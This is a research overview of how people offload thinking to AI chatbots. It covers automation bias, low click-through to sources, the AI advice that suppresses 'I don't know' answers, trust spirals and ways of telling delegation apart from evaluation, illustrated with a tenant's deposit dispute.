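# Delegating answers to AI chatbots: cognitive offloading, independent evaluation and the role of explanations

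## Cognitive offloading and what chatbots add to it

Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to reduce the mental work of a task. People offload memory to shopping lists and arithmetic to calculators. In the 2020s they also began using chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary language. These run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. A chatbot usually gives a conclusion with reasons attached, so it can replace more of a person's own work than the older tools could. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists now study whether users check the answer or simply accept it, when accepting it is sensible, and whether the attached reasons help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

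In the standard account, *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert (2016) define offloading as physical action that changes "the information processing requirements of a task" so that the task takes less thought. This includes actions that use no device, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, which saves having to rotate it mentally. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe the head tilt as offloading onto the body, and saving passwords on a computer as offloading into the world. Using a chatbot is also offloading into the world.

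Risko and Gilbert reviewed what triggers offloading and how it affects thinking. The usual explanation is that people compare the effort involved and use an aid when doing the work in their heads would take more. That comparison requires a fair idea of one's own abilities and the tool's, and people can be wrong about both.

### What people gain and what they give up

Offloading tends to make people better at the task in front of them and worse at remembering what they offloaded. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured both effects with a copying task. Students copied an arrangement of 12 pictures on a tablet that never showed the original and the copy at the same time. They could memorise several pictures at each look, or remember less and look back more often. For half of the 172 students in the first experiment, the researchers added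 a two-second wait before the original appeared. Those students looked back less often and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the arrangements more accurately in a later, unannounced test.

In a second experiment, the researchers told some students about the test beforehand, and offloading was still associated with weaker memory. In a third, they made some participants offload as much as the task allowed, and those who knew about the test avoided almost all of the loss in memory performance. Going back to the screen therefore did not in itself prevent learning. It freed attention, which participants mostly used for other things when they had no reason to learn the pictures.

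Most everyday offloading is a good trade-off, since nobody needs to memorize a shopping list. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that offloading is not harmful in itself and that its effect on a learner's skill depends on which part of the work the learner hands over. That part has varied considerably from one tool to the next.

### From notes to search engines

A written note stores information so that the writer does not have to remember it. The writer still has to decide what is worth writing down and, later, work out what the note means for the problem at hand.

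A calculator does the computation, but its user still chooses the operation, types the numbers and, at least in principle, judges whether the result is plausible. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether users make that judgment by programming an on-screen calculator to show results 15% too high on two of six problems. One of these asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used the calculator on this problem, 20 (21%) redid the calculation or overrode the result. On a division problem, 8 of 109 (7%) did so.

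The researchers then raised the error to 120%, which made the grandmother 114 years old. On that problem 61% of users reacted, but still only 15% did on the division. The larger error increased detection mainly when the problem described a real situation instead of bare numbers, and students with better number skills noticed more. A chance to win a gift card for good performance did not make them more suspicious. People seem to notice a wrong result when it conflicts with something they already know, and seldom because they set out to check.

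Web search takes over the work of finding information. The best-known study of its effects, by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner in 2011, reported that people who expected to have access to information in the future remembered the information itself less well, but remembered better where to find it. The paper also reported that hard trivia questions make people think of the internet, which slows them down when they name the colour of internet-related words. A large replication project did not find this second effect, and neither did Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. The memory result came from different experiments, so these failures do not refute it, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on this one paper. Other evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Gong and Yang (2024), *Google effects on memory*, which found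 such effects weaker among people who know more to begin with.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching also inflates people's estimates of their own knowledge, according to *Doom Researching* (2026). But in another experiment, described in a University of Cambridge commentary on Risko and Gilbert's review, people who could look up whatever they did not know became more pessimistic about their future performance.

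Still, a traditional results page only lists documents. The reader has to open a few, decide which to believe, notice where they conflict and draw a conclusion.

### What a chatbot returns

Suppose a tenant moved out of her flat six weeks ago. Her landlord is keeping the whole deposit because of scuffed walls and has sent no itemised bill. She describes this to a chatbot in two sentences, without mentioning where she lives, and asks whether he may do it. The reply is a confident no, with three reasons: tenants do not pay for ordinary wear and tear, which includes scuffs; a landlord has thirty days to send an itemised list of deductions, which have passed; and a landlord who misses the deadline loses the right to keep any of the deposit.

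If she had typed the same question into a traditional search engine, she might have found a housing department's guidance, a landlords' association's page, a forum thread and a law firm looking for clients. These pages would probably have disagreed, and she could have seen that. She would also have had to work out which of them applied to her. The chatbot's reply shows none of this. It is a single fluent text, with the sources already weighed and applied to her case and the conclusion already justified. Many chatbots now add links, but these appear below a conclusion she has already read.

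*Not all cognitive offloading is equal* makes roughly this distinction: people offload computation to calculators and memory to search engines, but with generative AI they can offload reasoning, synthesis and evaluation as well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that earlier tools left "the composition of thought" to the human. Chatbot users can hand that over too, and the researchers Shaw and Nave call doing so with minimal scrutiny cognitive surrender.

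Guingrich and colleagues propose a separate name for this change, belief offloading. A belief guides what a person does next, and other people can hold her answerable for it, whereas storing a phone number in a phone commits her to nothing. If the chatbot's reply convinces the tenant that her landlord owes her the money, she has offloaded the forming of that belief. On their account, the offloading becomes entrenched as she acts on the belief and reasons from it.

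The form of the reply makes this easy. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, observe that users can often get a ready-to-adopt response from a minimal prompt. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that chatbots imitate experts by using citations, structure and assertive phrasing, and that they present fabricated content as confidently as fact. If the thirty-day deadline were wrong, she could not tell from the tone of the reply.

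The old trade-off between performance and memory seems to extend to reasoning. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants write one short program by hand and another with a chatbot's help, then planted errors in both. Participants wrote much faster with the chatbot, but they later found 11% more of the errors in their own code than in the generated code, and took 20% less time to do it. The experiment was small and used a fairly modest model, but it tested the skill people need when a tool gets something wrong.

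Chatbots may save people effort more than time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 24 fairly simple tasks to 836 people, some working alone and some with a chatbot. They asked another 401 people to predict how long such tasks would take. This second group expected the chatbot to save over a minute per task. Overall it saved no time, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. People who used it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who worked alone.

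The chatbot responded in under three seconds on average, so people spent nearly all their time writing prompts and dealing with the replies. On a logic puzzle, where the replies were long and hard to follow, people with the chatbot took almost two minutes longer than people without it, so reading and understanding an answer can take longer than working it out.

### Reliance, overreliance, trust and automation bias

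Research on how people use machines has four terms for what may happen next, and everyday speech runs them together.

Reliance means acting on or adopting a system's output, regardless of how the user feels about the system. A driver who follows a navigation app's directions is relying on the app, even if she complains about it.

Overreliance means accepting wrong output or delegating a task when it is inappropriate to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts chatbot code that contains a security hole. The first part of the definition depends only on the outcome, so it also covers a careful user who accepts a wrong answer through bad luck.

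John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system because they are short of time, whether or not they trust it. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, described in Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025), one respondent used AI to save time and did not "have much room to ponder over the result".

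Automation bias covers two kinds of error. People follow an automated aid when other evidence contradicts it, or they miss a problem because they were relying on the aid to alert them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made the second kind of error when their automated navigation failed and they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. The aid also recommended the wrong action six times,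 and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust is a poor explanation for their errors. The students were steering with a joystick throughout, and a busy person may follow a prompt simply because it is there. Someone asking a chatbot about a deposit isn't occupied with a second task like this, but unlike the students, she has no accurate gauges to check the reply against.

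### What the tenant can do with the reply

She can adopt it. She copies the three reasons into an email, demands her money and thinks no more about the law.

She can question the first reply by asking the chatbot which statute sets the thirty-day limit, whether the answer depends on where she lives, or what her landlord would say in his defence. The new answers may well include something the first reply left out, but they come from the same system.

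She can instead test the reply by finding the official guidance for her area, looking up the deadline there, rereading her lease and searching her post for a bill she may have overlooked. This checks the reply against evidence that the chatbot did not write. Testing is the slowest option, and she has to know roughly what to look for.

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, more than 70% of the exchanges with the chatbot ended after a single turn, though the tasks were easier than a dispute with a landlord.

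## How a chatbot becomes the first source of answers

Asking a chatbot for information has become common in a couple of years. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and 49% said they used chatbots. Good Morning America reports that the share was 33% in 2024, although Pew worded the question differently then. The most common use was searching for information, which about four in ten of all adults did, including about half of those under 50. Fewer used chatbots for medical advice (20%) or news (13%).

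The trend is similar elsewhere. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Across these countries, the share of people who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. A smaller share in 2025, 21%, had used it to make text, images or other media.

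The evidence above does not show that people go to a chatbot first, and few say they do when pollsters ask. In a Pew poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% of Americans said they turned first to a chatbot for breaking news, compared with 28% for search engines and 36% for a preferred news organisation. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people across its markets use chatbots for news each week, and 24% of those users, or about 2% of everyone surveyed, say a chatbot is the first place they go for most things.

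Chatbots probably have more difficulty becoming the first source for news than for questions about rental deposits, because people already have favourite news outlets and hardly anyone has a favourite outlet for rental questions. Figures for questions like these would be more useful, but the surveys did not cover them.

Browsing records come closer to showing whether chatbots replace other sources. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked desktop browsing in 45,386 US households from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household began using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then fell. Between 20 and 30 weeks later, the drop was about 39% of the earlier average.

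Households choose when to start, though, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. So the researchers also looked at a date the households had not chosen, 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Existing users then used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches showed no detectable change overall. Only households that had previously searched relatively little cut back, by about 36%. If chatbots are becoming the first source of answers for anyone, it may be for people who were never heavy users of search engines.

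In November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume, counting only requests that trigger a web search, had reached a fifth of Google's. Shi and colleagues cite the claim but note that the news report of it gives no source for the Google figure.

### What people say about opening sources, and what logs record

The most obvious way to check an AI answer is to open one of the links beside it. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 33% of people who had seen an AI-generated answer in their search results said they always or often clicked its links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

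People click search results less often when Google places an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, above them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one, and an ordinary search result on 8%, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with a summary (26%) than on pages without one (16%).

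The study was observational, so the summaries may not have caused all of these differences. Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and for questions, and people may behave differently on those searches even without a summary. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for features of the query and for each person's habits.

The survey and the logs are hard to reconcile. If a third of people clicked at least half the time and saw as many summaries as everyone else, clicks would follow at least 16% of summaries. In the logs, they followed 1%. The method may explain some of the gap, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the search pages in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. Survey respondents may also have been remembering clicks on ordinary results. The Reuters Institute considers its survey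 answers broadly in line with web-tracking data, which seems generous. It also warns that people's accounts of their own behaviour can be wrong, and the logs deserve more weight here.

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines. The 4% is low partly because the large majority of respondents never use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the share is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The 42% is self-reported and covers people who follow the news unusually closely.

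Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit from it to an outside website in ten months. These figures are an imperfect measure of how much people check answers, because a session is not the same unit as a query, and many sessions involve drafting an email or fixing code, where there is no source to open. Google also used to offer mostly links, so clicking one was often the only way to get an answer.

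A user study avoids some of these problems because all the participants had references in front of them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but even then they clicked only about 12% of the time and hovered over a reference about 22% of the time. They were still highly satisfied, including with systems whose references were less accurate.

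Someone who doesn't click the links isn't necessarily being careless, since they may already know enough to recognise a right answer, or may not need one. But the tenant from the previous section needs a right answer and doesn't know enough to recognise it. If she behaves like most people in these logs, she will read the three reasons without clicking the links.

### Why people stop at the chatbot's answer

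The most obvious reason people ask a chatbot first is that it saves effort. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 39% of people who used chatbots for news said they did so because it was faster than the alternatives. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave speed as a main reason for trusting AI search answers, although a fast answer is no more likely to be right. One said the answer was "usually close to what I'm looking for". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people with limited time and attention fall back on a model's output when a task demands more than they can process. Checking an answer takes almost as much time and effort as it did before chatbots, but it now seems like more work because the answer itself arrives in three seconds.

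Fluency also matters, because until recently anyone who could write three well-organised paragraphs on deposit law had almost certainly learned some deposit law. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind text that resembles human writing, much as people see faces in clouds. On their account, knowing that the writer is a computer may not stop the impression. The paper is a conceptual review, so it explains why people might mistake fluency for understanding but doesn't measure how often they do. The user study of references fits this idea, since people were satisfied with plausible answers whose sources were poor.

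People also think that the chatbot knows more than they do. Many respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey said they trusted AI answers because the systems draw on vast numbers of textbooks, websites and scientific papers. A chatbot often does have more information than its user. Developers train these systems on more housing law than the tenant will ever read. But she needs the rule for where she lives, and she never told the chatbot where that is. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a general-purpose system can seem competent at everything. A person who has had good recipes and travel advice from a chatbot may also trust it on legal questions, though she has never asked it one before.

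Each answer that seems fine can also make checking the next one look more like a waste of time. Suppose the tenant has asked twenty questions before this one and every answer seemed fine. Even a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten would get twenty in a row right about 12% of the time, so the streak is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. And if she never checked the answers, she can't distinguish a right answer from an error that caused no trouble. She can therefore come to think the chatbot is more reliable without having learned much about it.

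A four-week study of 67 people who judged news headlines with a chatbot's help found some sign that people can drift into relying on one. According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, the researchers classed a fifth of the participants, about 13 people, as "Dependency Developers", who moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the group was small and the researchers identified the pattern through qualitative analysis.

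Finally, some people get AI answers without deciding to ask for them. In the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 54% of respondents had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, while 34% had used a standalone generative AI system. In Pew's 2026 survey, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. If the tenant typed her problem into Google as a full question, she would be fairly likely to get an AI summary. She would then have an answer before seeing any sources or thinking much about the problem herself.

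### What an available answer does to "I don't know"

Without a chatbot, the tenant might reasonably have concluded that she did not know whether her landlord could keep the money. Declining to answer because one does not know enough is called suspension of judgement. It is useful because a person who admits she doesn't know has a reason to find out.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how the availability of AI advice affects whether people say they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions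 so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did.

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, some alone and some with the option of sending each question to the model. People working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with the AI option. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so for Study 1b the researchers recruited another 310 people and used recorded answers instead. The rates in Study 1b were 44% and 3%.

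In these first two studies, a wrong guess had no penalty. In Study 2 (812 people), half of the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for declining to answer. Study 3 (843 people) repeated this with a reminder of the payment rule at every question. In Study 4 (853 people), the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a search summary does.

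| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: advice on request, reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: advice on request, reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: automatic advice, reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
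| 4: automatic advice, reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI declined to answer less often, but mostly gave wrong answers instead. In Study 3 without payment, people working alone answered about 41% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 88% for people with AI. The share of correct answers also fell, so people with AI gave up some answers they would have got right alone. By contrast, people advised by another person typically move only about a third of the way towards the adviser's view.

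People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, the researchers asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each question. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Asking for ratings may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why people in Study 2 declined less often even without AI. The researchers dropped the ratings in the later studies.

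Money helped a little. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that AI would blunt this effect. The second part of the prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, payment raised refusals by a similar, modest amount with AI and without it. It did make people ask the AI less often, 4.53 times out of six compared with 5.27, and in Studies 3 and 4 it improved accuracy only for those who had AI advice. (One sentence in the paper has this last result the wrong way round, but the figures are clear.)

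Still, under the payment rule, a person with the average results from Study 3 would lose about 3 cents over six questions when working alone and about 36 cents when using AI, while leaving every question blank would cost nothing.

The results were much the same whether advice appeared automatically or people had to request it. This matters for search summaries because it suggests that the effect does not depend on people choosing to consult an AI.

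#### How far the result goes

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know it was unreliable. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right about films has some reason to accept what it tells her about a film. Given what they knew, at least some of them were behaving sensibly and were unlucky in the questions they were given.

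The payment results are evidence against excusing all the participants for their wrong answers. The prospect of earning ten cents doubled the accuracy of people with automatic advice, from 7% to 14%, though the advice was the same. So some participants had reasons to doubt the advice, or could find them, but did not use them unless money was involved. The researchers did not record whether people looked elsewhere, so the study does not show how accuracy improved.

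The measure of refusal is also imprecise, because it included blank answers and random typing as well as "I don't know". The survey paid 30 pence, so some people in the groups without AI may not have bothered to answer, while those with AI could copy its answer with less effort. But payment should have made lazy participants try harder, and in Study 3 the group without AI declined more often when paid. Many of those refusals were therefore probably deliberate.

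A larger limit is that the researchers chose the questions because AI gets them wrong, and they used a weaker model than many people now have. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's car but often answered the others correctly. At least one piece of the recorded advice from Step 3.5 Flash was also right. It said the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, which the researchers' own answer key accepts. With a better model, many of the same participants would have copied correct answers and been better off.

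These experiments show how having an answer available affects whether people answer at all. They do not show how often chatbots mislead people. The researchers also did not test whether refusals fall as much when the advice is usually right, though it would be surprising if a better adviser made people more hesitant. Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender also varied whether the AI was right, but did not measure refusals.

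The cause is also unclear. People may trust the AI, a ready answer may make it feel easier to commit to one, or fluent text may stop the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make them pause. The result for the tenant would be similar in each case. She knew she didn't know the answer before she asked, but now she has a view about thirty-day deadlines and less reason to ring the housing office.

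### Does using a chatbot make people trust it more?

Some researchers think these mechanisms reinforce one another. Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School calls this an "AI-trust spiral". "The more I use AI, the more I trust it," he told Time, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Is AI making us think less?*. He says users then hand over more work and become less critical of the results. This is plausible, but it combines several causal claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

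People who use chatbots more tend to trust them more. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), students who frequently used ChatGPT trusted it more than those who rarely did. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 934 people. Those whose trust was one standard deviation higher used AI about 0.31 standard deviations more often, on average. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

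All three findings are correlations from a single point in time, so they don't show whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use. Gerlich puts use first, while the Reuters Institute suggests from its own data that trust affects whether people choose to use chatbots for news. Both explanations could be right, or a third factor such as enthusiasm for technology could increase use and trust.

Knowledge of AI does not consistently explain the pattern either. The students who said they understood language models better trusted ChatGPT less, while people in China who rated their own AI literacy highly trusted AI much more. These self-ratings may partly measure confidence.

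The link from trust to further use may also be less direct than a spiral implies. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no significant direct relationship between students' trust in a chatbot and their intention to use it. Trust was linked to intention indirectly, through how useful and easy to use the chatbot seemed. This may be because people who distrust a chatbot check its answers, which makes it less convenient. That would connect the spiral to saved effort, but the data are again correlational.

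Studies that follow people over time are more helpful, but there are fewer of them. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), 11 people described using AI more often as they came to trust it, some until it became a habit. They were recalling their own experience, and they used AI for emotional support, which differs from asking about a deposit. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves over repeated sessions. The study makes no claim about which of these caused the other, and neither is the same as believing the model's answers.

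In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The machine and tool videos affected people's trust in the models' output. In a second study, with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Because the videos were assigned at random, this is good evidence that what people hear about AI can change how they use its answers. But a video can change several beliefs at once, so the results do not isolate the effect of trust. They also do not show whether relying on a chatbot makes people trust it more, which is the other half of the spiral. The only evidence for that half comes from correlations and people's own recollections.

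Some evidence contradicts the claim that trusting people check less. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, among people who had seen AI search answers, 46% of those who trusted them said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. But these are the same self-reports that match the logs poorly, and people who trust an answer may click to read more about the subject rather than to check the answer. Some may also have come to trust the answers because they clicked and found that the sources agreed.

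Marcoccia and colleagues' payment results suggest that reliance on AI doesn't depend only on trust built up over time. The researchers assigned payment at random, so both groups should have started with similar trust in AI, yet participants who stood to lose ten cents on a wrong answer consulted it less often. The tenant could lose her whole deposit, which may be enough to make her look up the deadline even if she has trusted every answer so far.

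## The difference between delegating a question and evaluating an answer with help

Suppose the tenant does look up the deadline, finds the chatbot's figure of thirty days on an official page for her area, and writes to her landlord. She believes the same thing she would have believed without checking. But if the real limit were sixty days, she would have seen that on the page and dropped the argument. If she had instead copied the chatbot's reply straight into an email, she would have sent the wrong number.

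This suggests asking what would have happened if an answer the user accepted had been wrong but just as fluent and confident. If something she did would have led her to reject it, her approach counts as supported evaluation, even if the chatbot supplied most of the material she used. Otherwise, she delegated the question.

But an answer can be wrong in several ways. She could catch a wrong deadline by checking the official page, but the page might not cover whether scuffs count as ordinary wear or what a landlord loses by being late. She can therefore evaluate one part of a reply and delegate the rest, and most people probably do some of each. A good check would catch the errors a chatbot is likely to make, but it needn't catch every possible one. Someone whose careful check misses an unusual error has still evaluated the answer, unlike someone who checked nothing.

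### Why effort and engagement are poor guides

Effort is easier to observe than evaluation, but it doesn't reliably show whether someone has evaluated an answer. The tenant could spend half an hour turning the reply into a stern letter without ever doubting the thirty-day deadline, while a housing lawyer would notice a wrong deadline in seconds.

Follow-up questions are also weak evidence. If she asks for a simpler explanation of the wear-and-tear rule, she will probably get a clear one whether or not the rule applies to her. Guingrich and colleagues' account of belief offloading includes an "assisted" form, in which a user questions and refines the chatbot's replies but still ends up with a belief that depends on them.

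People's own sense of how much they contributed can be unreliable too. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a tool that traces which ideas in a conversation came from the user and which from the AI. After ten participants saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale. The sample is very small, and some participants may have deferred to the analysis. But if seeing an analysis can change these ratings so much, they are a poor basis for deciding whether someone evaluated an answer.

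*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with self-reports. Forty freelance developers had either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. People usually rely on tools more when they are short of time, but the two groups rated their mental effort almost identically (3.63 and 3.56).

The researchers' own measure did separate the groups. They estimated how many steps an average person would need to do the same work without AI, and calculated the fraction of those steps that the tool had saved:

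offloading score = (steps without AI − steps with AI) / steps without AI

If the tenant needed ten steps alone and four with a chatbot, her score would be 0.6. The developers with one hour averaged 0.45, and those with four hours averaged 0.31.

This score also depends on a counterfactual, though here it is how the user would have done the work without AI. The tenant could let a chatbot find the statute, summarise it and draft her letter, then read only the section that sets the deadline herself. Her offloading score would be high, but she would still catch a wrong deadline.

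Padmakumar and colleagues object that measures based on accepting or rejecting an output fail in long conversations. This objection also applies to the counterfactual test, because after a dozen exchanges there may be no single answer to accept. One then has to apply the test separately to each claim the user relies on, which is a lot of work.

### Discrimination

Nobody can rerun the tenant's conversation with a different answer and watch what she does. Researchers can instead give people many answers, some right and some wrong, and compare how often they accept each kind. The difference is called discrimination:

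discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 10 percentage points. If they accepted only 30% of wrong answers, it would be 60 points. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, because their decision doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

The share of answers that people accept overall can hide how many wrong ones they accept. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones, or 88 in total. Another accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, or 78 in total. The totals are fairly similar, but the first user accepted nearly three times as many errors.

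*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and argues for this kind of comparison over measures of trust or agreement. It points out that people can do well by following every recommendation from a very accurate system without assessing any of them.

Someone who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones does not always end up with more right answers. A third user who accepted everything would have 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The second user has only 72 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 22 questions still to settle. Which is better depends on how serious mistakes are and what she can do about the unsettled questions.

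The score also depends partly on how willing someone is to take advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates that willingness from the ability to tell good advice from bad using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out signals from noise. A simple subtraction can't fully separate the two. If a user learns that a chatbot is nearly always right, she may start to accept doubtful answers, and her discrimination score will fall even though she can spot them as well as before.

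Scores also depend on the kind of error. People would score higher on absurd answers than on subtly wrong ones, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

Discrimination also doesn't show where a person's judgement came from. Someone who already knew the thirty-day rule would accept a right answer and reject a wrong one without learning anything from the chatbot. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a method that records people's answers before they see the advice, to distinguish those who changed their minds from those who already agreed.

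### Shaw and Nave's routes

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3 for reasoning done by AI outside the person's head. They then describe several routes from a question to a response. Four of them concern delegation:

| Route | What the user does | Example with the tenant | Result of the counterfactual test |
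|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading | Keeps reasoning, with the AI as an aid | She asks for the general rules and works out whether they cover her case | Depends on which errors her reasoning would expose |
| Surrender | Reacts briefly, then accepts the answer without verifying it | She reads the reply, feels relieved and demands her money | Usually delegation |
| Autopilot | Adopts the output without thinking about the question at all | Her email program drafts a reply to the landlord and she sends it unread | Delegation |
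| Verify-then-adopt | Checks the answer, then accepts it | She compares the deadline with official guidance | Evaluation, as far as the check goes |

Shaw and Nave use "offloading" more narrowly than Risko and Gilbert, whose definition would cover all four.

The routes describe how a person thinks about an answer, while the test concerns what she would have done if the answer had been wrong, so they can give different results for the same case. The tenant might think hard about the reply and imagine her landlord's objections, yet still have no way of noticing a wrong deadline. She deliberated, so she did not surrender, but by the test she delegated the deadline. An experienced letting agent might accept the same reply at a glance, which looks like surrender, but he would have noticed a wrong deadline, so by the test he did not delegate it.

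Shaw and Nave measured surrender with something closer to the counterfactual test than to their own theory. They made a chatbot give wrong answers to some questions, then classified people as surrendering if they followed a wrong answer and as offloading if they overrode it and answered correctly. People who had consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers in 73% of cases.

This approach is reasonable because nobody can observe deliberation directly. But it classifies a person who reasoned carefully and still followed the chatbot as having surrendered. It also classifies a person who ignored the chatbot and solved the problem herself as having offloaded, though she delegated none of the work.

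### The boundaries of belief offloading

Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for belief offloading. The first is dependence, which means that the chatbot's output must be a significant cause of the person adopting the belief. The second is commitment, which means that she reasons from the belief or acts on it. The third is that the belief persists and keeps guiding what she thinks and does.

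Their paper is inconsistent about whether the third condition, persistence, is necessary. It first requires all three conditions, then says that the first two may be enough and that persistence marks the point where the belief becomes entrenched. It also describes belief offloading as a matter of degree. The looser version seems better, because a tenant who sends her landlord a false legal claim from a chatbot has already relied on the chatbot for a belief, even if she forgets it a week later.

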